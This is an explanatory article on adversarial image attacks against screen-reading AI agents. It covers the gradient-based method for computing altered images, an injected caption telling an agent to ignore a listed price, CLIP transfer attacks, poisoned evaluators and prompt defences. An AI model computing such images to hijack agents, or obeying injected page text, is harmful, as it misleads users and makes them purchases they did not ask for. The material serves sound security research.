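# Why image attacks that fool a vision model often fail to change what a multi-step AI agent does

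## Screen-reading agents and isolated image tests

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, computed change so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong or attacker-chosen output. Much of the early research was on image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category. Later research included vision-language models, which take images and text together and produce text. Developers now build these models into agents that operate a browser or a desktop. The agent takes a screenshot, its model chooses an action, ordinary software executes the action, and the agent looks at the screen again. An attacker who can make the model misread one picture controls only part of the input to one step of this cycle, so the task may still end as the user wanted.

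Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy the cheapest jet ski on a site. One seller, who is asking 3,500 dollars, has altered the photo in the listing too slightly for buyers to notice. The agent includes a captioner, a model that describes each image in words for the agent's main model. The altered photo makes the captioner write what the seller intended, which is that a jet ski stands in a driveway, that it is the cheapest item on the page at 500 dollars, and that the reader should ignore the labelled price. But the main model also has the screenshot and the text of the page, where the price is still 3,500 dollars, so the agent buys a cheaper jet ski from another seller.

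The purchase is hypothetical, but in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) got a captioner to produce the caption word for word. In their tests of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 92% of captions contained the attacker's text, but the attacker achieved the intended goal in only 31% of runs.

### How an attacker computes the image

A digital photo is a grid of numbers, usually from 0 to 255 for each colour of each pixel. The attacker fixes a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed to any of these numbers. Wu and colleagues used 16 levels out of 256, a common standard in this literature for changes that people do not notice, so a value of 120 can end up between 104 and 136.

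The attacker then searches for the most effective change within the budget. The usual method is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is about the strongest attack open to anyone who relies on gradients alone. Write x for the original image, δ for the change, z for the text that the attacker wants, and p(z | x + δ) for the probability that the model gives to that text when it receives the altered image. The objective is:

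maximise log p(z | x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Against a classifier, an attacker who would accept any wrong answer maximises the model's error on the correct label instead.

Each round of the search has two parts. The gradient, written ∇, gives for every pixel value the direction in which a small change makes the target text more likely. The update step keeps only the sign of that direction and moves every value by the same small amount α:

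δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log p(z | x + δ))

After enough steps some values will have left the permitted range. The projection moves each of them back to the nearest permitted value:

δᵢ ← min(ε, max(−ε, δᵢ))

A value that started at 120 and has reached 138 goes back to 136. The attacker also has to keep the picture a valid picture, so a value that started at 250 stops at 255, although the budget alone would let it reach 266. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, who attack agents that control a whole desktop, round every value to an integer as well, because a screenshot cannot store fractions. The search repeats these steps until the model produces the target text or the probability stops rising. (The name speaks of descent because raising the log-probability is the same as lowering its negative, the loss.)

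The method rarely depends on a lucky starting point. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual images from two small classification datasets, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This helps explain why attacks on a single model succeed so often. However, the experiment tested classifiers on their own, with no later steps that used their output.

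Computing the gradient requires access to the model's parameters, so the attack is white-box. A black-box attacker, who cannot inspect the parameters, can compute the image on another model and hope that it transfers. An attack transfers if it also works on a model, screen or prompt other than the one it was computed on.

### One turn of the agent loop

Each turn starts with a screenshot, which the model seldom receives at full size. The sample code in *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for desktop control with Claude models, limits the image to 1,568 pixels on its long edge and 1.15 million pixels in total. A screen of 1,512 by 982 pixels therefore shrinks to about 1,330 by 864. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, which can weaken a change that the attacker worked out pixel by pixel. Aichberger and colleagues account for this by including a differentiable approximation of the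 resizing step in their search for an attack. Claude can also use a zoom action to see one region of the screen in full detail, so the same product photo may reach the model at two scales within one task.

Many agents next mark what the model can click. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test environment of self-hosted shopping, classified-advertising and forum sites, to which Wu and colleagues later added their attacks. In one version of the agent, a script draws a numbered box around every clickable element on the page. The number serves as a candidate label, so the model can answer "click [21]" without estimating a position on the screen. Other agents list the elements as text, taken from the simplified page description that browsers provide for assistive software. Some also add a caption for each image, written by a captioner.

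Current commercial tools have partly moved away from labels. Claude's desktop tool uses pixel coordinates on the screenshot. OpenAI also supports coordinate clicks, but recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short programs to operate the interface.

The marked-up screenshot is only one of five parts of the model's input that Aichberger and colleagues list. The others are the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, information about earlier steps, and text descriptions of the marked elements. A seller's photo takes up a small area of the screenshot. If the agent uses a captioner, the photo also affects one line of text. The seller does not control the rest of the input.

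The model answers in free text. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that recommends clicking element 21 because it matches the target product. An action parser, the code that extracts an executable command from the model's text, keeps the click and the number and discards the explanation. The agent's software then finds element 21 and clicks it. In a coordinate-based agent, the software scales the position back up to the real screen before clicking. The page changes, and the agent takes a new screenshot.

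Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, write the whole turn in three equations:

yₜ = M(Iₜ, b, hₜ)

aₜ = P(yₜ)

Eₜ₊₁ = T(Eₜ, aₜ)

Here M is the model, Iₜ is the screenshot at step t with the attacker's image in it, b is the user's task, and hₜ is the history. The parser P turns the model's text yₜ into an action aₜ. The rule T then updates the environment from state Eₜ to Eₜ₊₁, where the environment is everything on the computer or website that an action can change. The attacker's pixels enter in the first equation, and the user's outcome depends on the last state.

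Claude can return several actions in one turn, such as a click followed by typing. The software runs them in order before the model gets another screenshot, so a misreading can affect several actions before the model can check the result.

### What the agent carries from turn to turn

Both the conversation and the state of the browser or desktop persist between turns, and OpenAI warns developers not to confuse them. The conversation consists of the request, the model's earlier answers and the results that came back. An item in the shopping cart stays there even if the conversation no longer contains the step that added it.

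Screenshots fill up the conversation quickly, at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens each (a token is the unit of text or image data used to measure a model's input). Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) suggests keeping the three latest screenshots by default and replacing older ones with a short placeholder, in batches of 25. For long tasks, the company adds a written summary that replaces the earlier conversation and preserves the user's instructions. For its newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic advises against deleting old screenshots, because doing so invalidates the reasoning that the model recorded after them.

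An altered photo can therefore stay in the model's input long after the agent has left the page, or it can drop out within a few dozen turns, leaving only what the model wrote about it. An outside seller cannot see the settings that determine which happens.

### What the two kinds of test score

An isolated test scores an attack by one model's output on one image or screenshot. The attack succeeds if a classifier picks the wrong class or a captioner produces the attacker's caption. For a vision-language model, the test is usually whether a chosen string appears in the answer. An early example is *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which describes its attack as the first on neural image captioning. The researchers altered a photo of a stop sign so that the captioner described a teddy bear on a bed, and they reached 95.8% success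 with randomly assigned captions. Scoring the caption was appropriate because it was the system's final output.

An agent test can also measure later stages of the loop, mainly through step success and task success. Step success means that the agent executes the attacker's intended action at one decision point, such as clicking on the attacker's listing. Task success means that the attacker's intended outcome is in place when the run ends, such as a completed order or a deleted file. Measuring task success requires a whole-task run, in which the agent works from the user's request to the end of the task and a script then checks the final state. Papers report an "attack success rate" for all of these goals, from matched strings to completed purchases, and the rates are comparable only if the goal is the same.

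An attack can fail and still disrupt the user's task. Wu and colleagues measured how often the agent reached the attacker's goal under attack, and how often it reached the user's goal without an attack. A run in which the agent gets confused and achieves neither goal counts as a failed attack. Their 31% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the agent did what the user asked in the other runs.

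Han and colleagues tested only decision points where the agent, when not attacked, completed its task and chose a product other than the attacker's. This excludes cases where the agent would have picked the attacker's product anyway, so every success they count is a change in the agent's choice.

Part of the distance between the two kinds of test comes from the way attackers compute their images. Liu and colleagues set out what an attacker would ideally maximise, with G as a check on whether the final state of the environment, E_T, is the one the attacker wants:

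maximise Pr[G(E_T) = 1]

Attackers can't compute gradients through a parser or a live website, so they instead minimise the model's loss on a target string, averaged over a set of screenshots and models. They then measure how much of the effect survives in the running agent. Like an isolated test, this loss evaluates only the model's text output.

### What isolated tests hold fixed, and the usual threat model

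Isolated tests usually let the attacker alter the whole image, whereas in the web tests of Wu and colleagues about 95% of the screenshot is out of reach. The attacker normally knows the prompt too, which is often as simple as a request to describe the picture. An agent's prompt contains a request from someone the attacker doesn't know and a record of what the agent has done so far. An isolated test also normally ends after one answer, so no later screenshot can reveal the mistake. The attacker can also aim at one fixed string, while in an agent the answer the attacker needs may vary, since candidate labels can change between page loads.

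Not every attack on a single model operates under all of these conditions, and researchers who study agents relax them to different degrees. The table compares four of the works above.

| Work | What the attacker alters | Limit on the change | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The whole photo | A penalty on the total squared change, no fixed cap per pixel | The attacker's caption |
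| Wu and colleagues | One image, under 5% of the page's pixels | 16 steps out of 256 | The final page state or the agent's reply |
| Han and colleagues | One image, such as a product thumbnail | 16 steps out of 255 | The executed click and, separately, the finished purchase or booking |
| Liu and colleagues | One region of 700 by 500 pixels | About 32 steps out of 255 | Separate scores for the string, the parsed action and the changed environment |

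The three agent studies share what is now the usual threat model, the statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. The attacker controls only one image on a page, the trigger image. In Wu and colleagues' study, the attacker is an ordinary user of the platform, such as a seller, who can upload a product photo but cannot change other people's listings or the site's design. The attacker cannot change the user's request to the agent, the agent's instructions or the model's parameters. Han and colleagues also rule out adding text or changing the page's code.

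"Nothing else" describes only the moment of the attack, and the attacker may know a great deal beforehand. Han and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both assume white-box access to the target model when computing the image. This is realistic for agents built on models with public weights, and it is close to a worst case for them. In the captioner attack of Wu and colleagues, the attacker can inspect only the captioner, not the main model.

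The threat model also assumes that the agent sees the image. Wu and colleagues start each run at the point where the trigger image appears, on the reasonable ground that a success rate means little if the agent never sees the trigger. Their rates therefore apply only once the agent has reached the image, while a real seller would first need the agent to open the right page.

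## Probability models of an attack passing through the loop

The altered photo in the jet ski example leads to a sale only if five conditions hold. The agent has to see the photo, and the photo has to shift the model's answer towards the seller's listing. The parser has to extract the command that the seller intended, and the command has to act on the intended element of the page. The effect then has to last until the end of the task, which it does not if the agent later removes the jet ski from the cart. Each condition presupposes the ones before it, so the probability of task success is a product:

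Pr(task success) = Pr(seen) × Pr(shifted | seen) × Pr(parsed | shifted) × Pr(right element | parsed) × Pr(lasts | right element)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor covers only the runs in which all the earlier conditions held, so the equation is exact even if the conditions influence one another. The equation leaves out only the runs in which the agent does what the attacker wants for some other reason.

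The table works through an example with invented numbers.

| Condition | Chance, given the earlier conditions | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the image | 90% | 90% |
| The image shifts the model's answer | 80% | 72% |
| The answer parses to the intended command | 85% | 61% |
| The command acts on the intended element | 80% | 49% |
| The effect lasts to the end | 70% | 34% |

Every factor is at least 70%, yet the attack succeeds in only about a third of runs. An isolated test measures something close to Pr(shifted | seen). If a perfect image raised that factor from 80% to 100%, the attack's success rate would rise only from 34% to 43%.

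The conditions that come after the model's answer are easy to overlook. Han and colleagues point out that different renderings of a page can change both the set of elements offered to the model and the link between the model's answer and the browser's action. An answer of "click [21]" may therefore parse correctly and still open another seller's listing. Liu and colleagues note that a correctly parsed command can also fail, for example because the wrong window has the keyboard focus. Their attack success rates fell from 84.5% for the target text to 47.0% for the parsed action and 20.3% for the final state. About 43% of the attacks that produced the intended action therefore achieved the intended result. Dividing the parsed-action rate by the target-text rate gives 56% for the earlier step, but this is only a rough guide, because the researchers treat the text score as an offline measure and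 the other two as online ones.

The losses can also be concentrated at one or two points. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) covers attacks that use written instructions in emails. Only 0.72% of the submitted attacks fully succeeded. Detection stopped 49.66%, and another 46.80% got past detection but the agent never called a tool, such as a function for sending messages.

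Readers can also use the product to adjust a published success rate. Wu and colleagues start their runs at the trigger image, so Pr(seen) is 1 in their tests. If an agent would open the seller's page in only 30% of real runs (an invented figure), their 31% success rate would fall to about 9%.

### The agent graph

A single product of probabilities describes one path through an agent, and many agents have more than one. An altered photo can reach the main model through both the screenshot and a caption. Some agents also have an evaluator, a component that reviews the finished attempt and can trigger another attempt. Wu and colleagues therefore model the agent as a directed graph whose nodes are the environment, the agent's components and a finish node. An edge runs from one node to another if the second takes the first's output as input.

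Each edge e has a weight λ(e) between 0 and 1. To compute it, the researchers look at every output c that passes along the edge, such as a caption, and ask how much damage it could do at most. They call this the adversarial influence of c, written AdvIn(c). It is the tightest upper bound on the expected attack success rate once c has passed along the edge, provided that the attacker interferes with no component further downstream. The weight is the average over all the outputs that the edge carries:

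λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)]

AdvIn(c) is an upper bound on the attack's success rate because no unattacked component downstream can push the rate above it. It is the tightest such bound because some conceivable component would reach it. For captions, that component is a main model that follows the caption exactly. If the environment is deterministic, AdvIn(c) is 1 for a caption that would lead such a model to the attacker's goal, and 0 for any other caption. An action scores 1 if it leads to the attacker's goal. The weight of an edge is then the share of the outputs passed along it that serve the attacker.

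Wu and colleagues give an example in which 80% of captions instruct the main model to pursue the attacker's goal, and the main model follows those captions half of the time. The edge from the captioner to the main model has a weight of 0.8. This weight doesn't depend on how often the main model follows the captions, since a different model might follow all of them. The edge that carries the main model's actions has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, because only 40% of actions can lead to the attacker's goal, whatever happens afterwards. Dividing 0.4 by 0.8 gives 0.5, the conditional probability that the main model follows such a caption. In the tests of the GPT-4o agent with a captioner, the weight fell from 0.92 on the edge into the main model to 0.31 on the edge out of it.

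A weight depends only on what happens upstream, so researchers who replace the main model can keep the 0.8 weight and measure only the edges after it. They can also compare the weights before and after a component. Wu and colleagues call a component "robustifying" if the weight falls as information passes through it.

Unlike a simple chain, the graph can represent second attempts. An edge counts as 0 in any run where the agent does not use it. If an evaluator accepts the first attempt 40% of the time, the edge from the environment into the second attempt can have a weight of at most 0.6. Overall attack success is the sum of the runs that end with a harmful first attempt and those that end with a harmful second attempt.

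An extra checking component that receives only trusted input typically adds another factor below 1 to the attack's probability of success, which makes the agent safer. But if the altered image also reaches the checker, the graph gains a new edge of weight 1 from the environment, and the attacker has a second way in. A fooled checker can approve a harmful attempt or reject a good one, so attack success may rise.

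### Why a shift in probabilities may leave the choice unchanged

The factor Pr(shifted | seen) depends on a threshold that the notation does not show. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software selects one. Greedy decoding always selects the most likely token.

Suppose that a shopping agent's model gives 90% to the candidate label of the cheapest jet ski and 2% to the label of the attacker's listing. (These numbers are invented.) An altered photo then raises the attacker's label to 40% and lowers the cheapest one to 55%. By the attacker's own objective, this is great progress, since the target has become 20 times as likely. The agent still clicks on the cheapest jet ski. The click changes only if

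p(target) > p(v) for every other token v

An average can be just as misleading. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) studies models that write the position of a click digit by digit. In one example, the attacker wants the digit 5, and the model assigns a probability of 48% to 1, 16% to 8 and 36% to 9. The average weighted by these probabilities is exactly 5, but the model writes 1.

An answer longer than one token has to pass the threshold repeatedly. When Ran and Zhao compute an attack, they give the model the target answer and measure how likely each token is given the correct tokens before it. During the test, the model has to produce those earlier tokens itself, and one wrong token changes the probabilities of every token after it.

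An attacker who only wants to disrupt the task has an easier job, because the attack just has to make some other token more likely than the correct one. If the parser can't extract a click from the answer, Ran and Zhao count the attack as a success when the aim was to prevent the correct click, and as a failure when the aim was to cause a particular one.

The threshold can also help the attacker. If two listings suit the user about equally well, the model might give 46% to one and 44% to the other, and moving just over one percentage point from the first to the second would reverse the choice. An image that fails against a precise request may therefore succeed against a vague one. The result also depends on the decoding method, because some agents draw the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. In the jet ski example, such an agent would pick the attacker's label in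 40% of runs, whereas an agent with greedy decoding would never pick it.

### Recovery and repeated exposure

A long task gives the agent more chances to correct a mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an altered image makes the agent deviate from the user's task in 90% of runs. At each of five later steps, the agent has a 20% chance of noticing the problem and undoing it. The deviation survives to the end with probability

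0.9 × (1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.29

An attack that succeeds on 90% of steps succeeds on 29% of tasks. Each new screenshot gives the agent a chance to recover. For example, the checkout page may show that the jet ski costs 3,500 dollars.

How often real agents recover is hard to infer from their general ability. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) analyses 3,718 runs of eleven models on 169 tasks, with both detailed and concise instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks, about 64%, but had the lowest reported score for recovering from its mistakes, which were ordinary errors made without an attacker. An agent may finish many tasks because it rarely makes mistakes, even if it is poor at noticing them.

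An attack that depends on the agent's memory can also fade without any correction. *SynChain* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested compromised models that plant harmful content in files which the agent reuses in later tasks. The average success rate was over 93% when the harm was meant to occur in the first task of a chain and over 72% when it was meant to occur in the second. The paper attributes the decline over longer chains to the agent's software, which summarises and shortens the agent's memory between tasks.

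The five later steps don't protect the user if the first wrong action is irreversible. If the agent has already sent a payment, for example, it can't recover, and the attack succeeds in 90% of runs rather than 29%.

Irreversible actions also make repetition useful to the attacker. Suppose that an agent comes across the altered image eight times in the course of its work, and that each exposure independently carries a 10% chance of an irreversible action. The chance of at least one is

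1 − (1 − 0.1)⁸ ≈ 0.57

An attack that fails nine times out of ten on each exposure is therefore more likely than not to succeed at least once in eight exposures. Security analysts represent both patterns in attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps an attacker could take to reach a goal. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes software that generates these trees and combines the probabilities of the steps through AND and OR gates. The five conditions at the start of this section form an AND gate because all of them must hold. The eight exposures form an OR gate because one success is enough.

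### Where independence fails

Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, but the same image shown to the same model tends to fail repeatedly or succeed repeatedly. In the extreme case, the 10% success rate is an average over ten settings, and the image always works in one of them and never in the other nine. Eight exposures within one setting then give a 10% chance of success instead of 57%. For recovery, the corresponding extreme favours the attacker. If a fifth of the affected agents notice the mistake at the first opportunity and the rest never do, the deviation survives in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of runs instead of 29%.

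Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a formula for repeated attempts to obtain harmful answers from language models. They assume that each harmful request has its own success probability and that attempts on the same request are independent. The success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. Their result for the chance that N attempts all fail can be written as a product:

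Pr(no success in N attempts) = ∏ (β + k) / (α + β + k), for k = 0 to N − 1

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the average success probability is still 10%, but the probability is close to 0 in most cases and close to 1 in a few. The chance of at least one success in eight exposures is then about 24%. For large N, the chance of no success shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), so a thousand times as many exposures would only halve that chance. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

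Tests on agents show the same clustering, although the attacks were written instructions rather than altered images. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of five attack goals against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate was 57% for one attempt and 80% after 25 attempts. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been nearly 100%, but some goals were much harder to achieve than others.

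Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes tests in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. Five attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning, all in the same scenario. Against Claude Fable 5, 2.5% of attempts succeeded. If each attempt had independently had a 2.5% chance of success, a given scenario would have had less than a 1% chance of ending with no successes, yet eight of the 14 did. The successes may have clustered partly because the attacker refines its methods as it goes and can reuse what has worked.

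Dependence also makes it risky to multiply success rates from separate experiments. Suppose an attack always passes each of two successive steps on half of all pages, and passes each step 20% of the time on the other half. Each step has an average pass rate of 60%, and multiplying the averages gives 36%. But the attack passes both steps on 52% of pages, because the pages where it passes the first step are mostly the ones where it also passes the second. To get the right figure, researchers have to measure the second step on the runs where the attack passed the first.

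## Experiments that trace an attack through an agent's components

In a study presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, Wu and colleagues used the edge weights described above to measure losses of this kind inside working agents. Their main results come from two OpenAI models, GPT-4V and GPT-4o, in versions released by May 2024. Both models are several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed today. Later researchers have repeated parts of the study on other models, with mixed results.

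### The 200 tasks

The test set, VWA-Adv, has 200 tasks on VisualWebArena's sites. To make each one, the researchers ran the best available agent on ordinary VisualWebArena tasks until it completed one. They then randomly chose an image or a piece of text that the agent had seen during that task and put it under the attacker's control. Finally, they wrote a goal for the attacker, with success criteria different from the user's, and a script to check whether the goal was met.

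The attacker has two types of goal. In "illusioning", the attacker wants the agent to act on a false belief about an item, such as its colour, its price, its rank in a list or the seller's email address. In "goal misdirection", the attacker wants the agent to do something the user did not ask for, such as adding the item to the cart or upvoting a post. Depending on the goal, the script checks the cart, the address of the final page, the text the agent entered in a form, or the agent's reply to the user.

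The researchers started each run at the trigger image and selected tasks that agents could do. Selecting such tasks probably raises the attack success rates too, because an agent has to be fairly competent to carry out an attacker's goal. Wu and colleagues found that, across models and settings, agents that completed more tasks without an attack tended to be easier to attack.

### From an altered caption to the attacker's goal

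Koh and colleagues chose BLIP-2, a small public model, as the captioner for VisualWebArena's agents because it did slightly better than a larger captioner and needed less memory. Anyone can download BLIP-2's parameters, so an attacker can use them to compute an adversarial image even if the agent's main model is closed.

The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the main model. It also includes an attack that placed text in the attacker's own listing without altering any image.

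| What the attacker does | How the agent gets its captions | Captions that serve the attacker | Attacker's goal met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters an image, using the captioner's parameters | Public captioner | 92% | 31% |
| Alters an image, using other public models | GPT-4o writes them | 38% | 19% |
| Alters an image, using other public models | No captions | Not applicable | 10% |
| Adds text to the listing | No captions | Not applicable | 40% |

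In the first row, GPT-4o acted on about a third of the altered captions (31 divided by 92). With GPT-4V as the main model, the attack met its goal in 67% of runs. The captioner runs before the main model and doesn't depend on it, so the 92% should hold for both agents. GPT-4V therefore acted on nearly three quarters of the altered captions. Testing the captioner alone would have given both agents the same score, even though the attack met its goal more than twice as often with GPT-4V.

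Wu and colleagues' best guess is that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which text from a web page has less authority than the user's request. They had no access to the training, so they could not test this.

The text attack puts the attacker's words in front of the main model every time, and GPT-4o met the attacker's goal in 40% of runs. If GPT-4o had acted on altered captions just as often, the captioner attack would have succeeded in about 37% of runs (92% of 40%), which is not far above the actual 31%. A public captioner thus gives someone who can only change a photo nearly as much power as someone who can write on the page. In both attacks, GPT-4o often followed the false text over the screenshot, even though every user task in the set requires looking at the screenshot.

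*AgentVigil* (2025) reports a re-run of the text attack, with the tasks split into sets of 99 and 100. Against GPT-4o, the original attack texts succeeded in 36% of the first set and 44% of the second, an average of 40%, which matches what Wu and colleagues found. Two newer models were no more resistant, with rates of 47% and 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 49% and 50% for an experimental version of Gemini 2 Flash. The rates for the smaller GPT-4o-mini were 8% and 29%, so the choice of tasks can matter a great deal.

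Other re-runs agree less well. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *AgentTypo* a success rate of only 5% for GPT-4o with what they describe as the same attack texts. They count an attack as successful only if it works in three separate trials, and they use a language model to score the results. These choices may explain part of the gap, but an eightfold difference is a reason not to compare rates across these papers too closely.

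### Attacks computed on other models

If the agent has no public component, the attacker has to compute the image on other models and rely on transfer. Wu and colleagues used four versions of CLIP, a public model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture ends up close to its description. The attacker chooses a target description z, such as "a white cellphone", and a description z⁻ to move away from, such as "a black cellphone". The objective is:

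maximise Σᵢ [cos(Eᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z)) − cos(Eᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(z⁻))], subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j

Here Eᵢ and Tᵢ are the image and text encoders of the i-th CLIP model, and cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The objective doesn't include the agent's main model or actions. The attacker hopes that an image that looks like a white phone to four CLIP models will also look like one to GPT-4o.

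The attack works more often when the image is computed against several models. In a separate test on GPT-4V, 71% of the images altered using four CLIP models and a second description led to a caption equivalent to the target. The share was 46% without the second description, and between 9% and 31% with only one CLIP model, depending on the model. The researchers suspect that an image computed against several models at once exploits weaknesses that the models share.

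In the agent, 38% of GPT-4o's own captions supported the attacker's goal, and the attacker met that goal in 19% of runs. GPT-4o thus seems to have acted on about half of these captions, compared with a third of those from the public captioner. Wording may be one reason, since many of the texts that the attack made the public captioner produce contained commands or odd claims about prices, while the CLIP targets were short, ordinary descriptions. The altered photo also appeared in the screenshot, where it supported the false caption.

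Developers add captions to make agents more accurate, but captions written by the model itself roughly doubled the attack's success rate, which fell to 10% without them. To write a caption, the model looks at only the photo, much as in an isolated test, and any mistake then enters the agent's input as plain text. An agent without captions sees the photo only as a small part of a screenshot.

Li and colleagues repeated the CLIP attack on agents that write their own captions. It succeeded in 23% of cases with GPT-4o, 22% with GPT-4V, 17% with GPT-4o-mini, 14% with Claude 3 Opus and 12% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The GPT-4o figure is close to the 19% that Wu and colleagues reported. When Han and colleagues later re-tested VWA-Adv's image attacks on open models and counted only executed clicks, success rates ranged from 8.9% to 15.6%.

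In Li and colleagues' tests, the attack never got an agent to give a wrong email address, and it succeeded on only 14% of colour goals and 12% of location goals. They argue that this kind of alteration can change a simple attribute such as a colour but can't encode exact text. Their results support the claim about text better than the claim about simple attributes. Their alternative method, which writes readable words into the image, succeeded on 65% of email address goals, 42% of colour goals and 75% of location goals. However, people can read the words too, and the researchers concede that high success rates require fairly conspicuous text.

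The limit on exact text applies to the CLIP attack, not to altered images in general. Wu and colleagues made the public captioner name a false seller word for word because they could optimize the image against that captioner's actual output. A CLIP embedding captures what a picture broadly resembles, and an image can resemble a page with an email address without showing any particular address.

The two groups disagree about resizing. Li and colleagues say the alterations easily stop working when software rescales the image. But Wu and colleagues showed the altered images to GPT-4V at different resolutions and found little change in how often the attack worked. At least for this attack, then, the drop from 19% to 10% is probably due less to resizing than to everything else in the screenshot.

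### Image size and competing text

To find out what weakens the CLIP attack in a screenshot, Wu and colleagues built an artificial page with four images on a blank background. The first was altered, and the other three were ordinary pictures of different items. They asked the model for the first image that fitted the attacker's description, so the attack succeeded if the model picked the altered one. They varied the size of the images and the page, and in half the conditions they added text with information about the original images.

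| Image size and page size, in pixels | Image's share of the page's width | Success without other text | Success with other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 and 2,048 | 1/16 | 29% | 13% |
| 256 and 2,048 | 1/8 | 40% | 33% |
| 128 and 512 | 1/4 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 and 512 | 1/2 | 55% | 38% |

Without other text, success rose steadily with the image's share of the width, as expected if the altered pixels compete with the rest of the page for influence on the answer. A random choice among four images would select the altered one 25% of the time, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the success rates themselves.

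Competing text lowered the success rate in every row, by about half for 128-pixel images and by less than a third for 256-pixel images. With competing text, a 256-pixel image on the large page succeeded more often (33%) than a 128-pixel image on the small page (22%), even though it took up a smaller share of the page's width. Relative size is evidently not the only factor. A larger image may show the false content clearly enough to succeed despite the text.

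The text makes the attack harder because it is a second source of information about the item, and the attacker can't change it by altering the photo. If the photo suggests a white phone but the title lists it as black, the title raises the probability of the correct answer, so the image has to shift the model's probabilities further to change its choice. Real listings nearly always have titles and descriptions, so the right-hand column is closer to ordinary shopping. Wu and colleagues suggest that phone apps may be more exposed than desktop sites, since an image often fills more of a phone's screen.

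The size of the altered image also matters when the attacker has full access to the model. Han and colleagues placed four images of equal size on a page, one of them altered, and computed a new attack for each size on the model under test. Average success over five models was 62.8% when the altered image covered 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. Full access offsets much, but not all, of the disadvantage of a small image. The researchers name small thumbnails as one likely reason their attack did worst on a home-services site.

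An attacker who controls both the photo and the text no longer has to overcome the text. *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that altering only the image or only the text was usually too weak to redirect an agent, and that altering both gave the highest success in every scenario tested. How much the text adds seems to depend on its quality. In Li and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, adding the original attack text to the CLIP attack raised success only from 23% to 26%. Adding text to their own method, which refines the wording over many attempts, raised success from 45% to 68%.

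### Evaluators and tree search

Some agents use extra computation to check or compare their actions. Wu and colleagues tested two such designs, each with GPT-4o and the public captioner. In the first, if an evaluator rejects the agent's attempt, it writes a note on what went wrong, and the agent tries once more. In the second, called tree search, the main model proposes several actions at each step, a value function scores them, and the agent takes the best one.

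| Agent | Only the main model gets the altered caption | Both parts get it | Only the added part gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added part | 31% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| With an evaluator | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| With tree search | 26% | 38% | 8% |

An evaluator with clean input stopped many harmful attempts. Out of every 100 runs, the first attempt served the attacker in 31, and the evaluator accepted 18 of those. Another seven runs served the attacker on the second attempt, so the attack succeeded in 25 runs overall.

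When the evaluator also received the altered caption, it accepted 21 harmful first attempts. Second attempts changed more, with successes rising from seven to 15. The evaluator also began rejecting good attempts, and in 6% of runs its note steered the agent towards the attacker's goal. Even when the main model saw only clean captions, fooling the evaluator led the agent to the attacker's goal in 8% of runs.

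Tree search gave similar results for a slightly different reason. The agent needs several actions to compare, so it has to consider some that the main model rates as unlikely. One of these may be the action the attacker wants, and a fooled value function can give it the top score.

With 200 tasks, a rate of 31% has a standard error of about three percentage points. The plain agent differs from the extended ones by five to seven points, so no single difference is conclusive. The gaps between clean and altered input are larger, at 11 points for the evaluator and 12 for tree search, and so are less likely to be due to chance.

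The researchers created the clean condition by giving the added component a clean caption. A developer doesn't know which image an attacker has altered, and an evaluator that reads the same screenshots and captions as the main model also receives the altered content. For such an agent, 36% and 38% are the more realistic figures.

### Defences

Wu and colleagues then tried to protect the GPT-4o agent from the captioner attack. The simplest defense was a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that told the model to ignore instructions found on the page and to trust the images whenever they conflicted with their descriptions. The attack's success rate did not fall below the original 31%. A stricter prompt, which told the model to stop as soon as it noticed a conflict or a suspicious instruction, didn't help either.

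Next, GPT-4o paraphrased all untrusted text before the main model read it, which lowered the attack success rate slightly, to 27.5%. Paraphrasing may weaken a command by changing its wording, but an accurate paraphrase preserves false information such as a wrong price.

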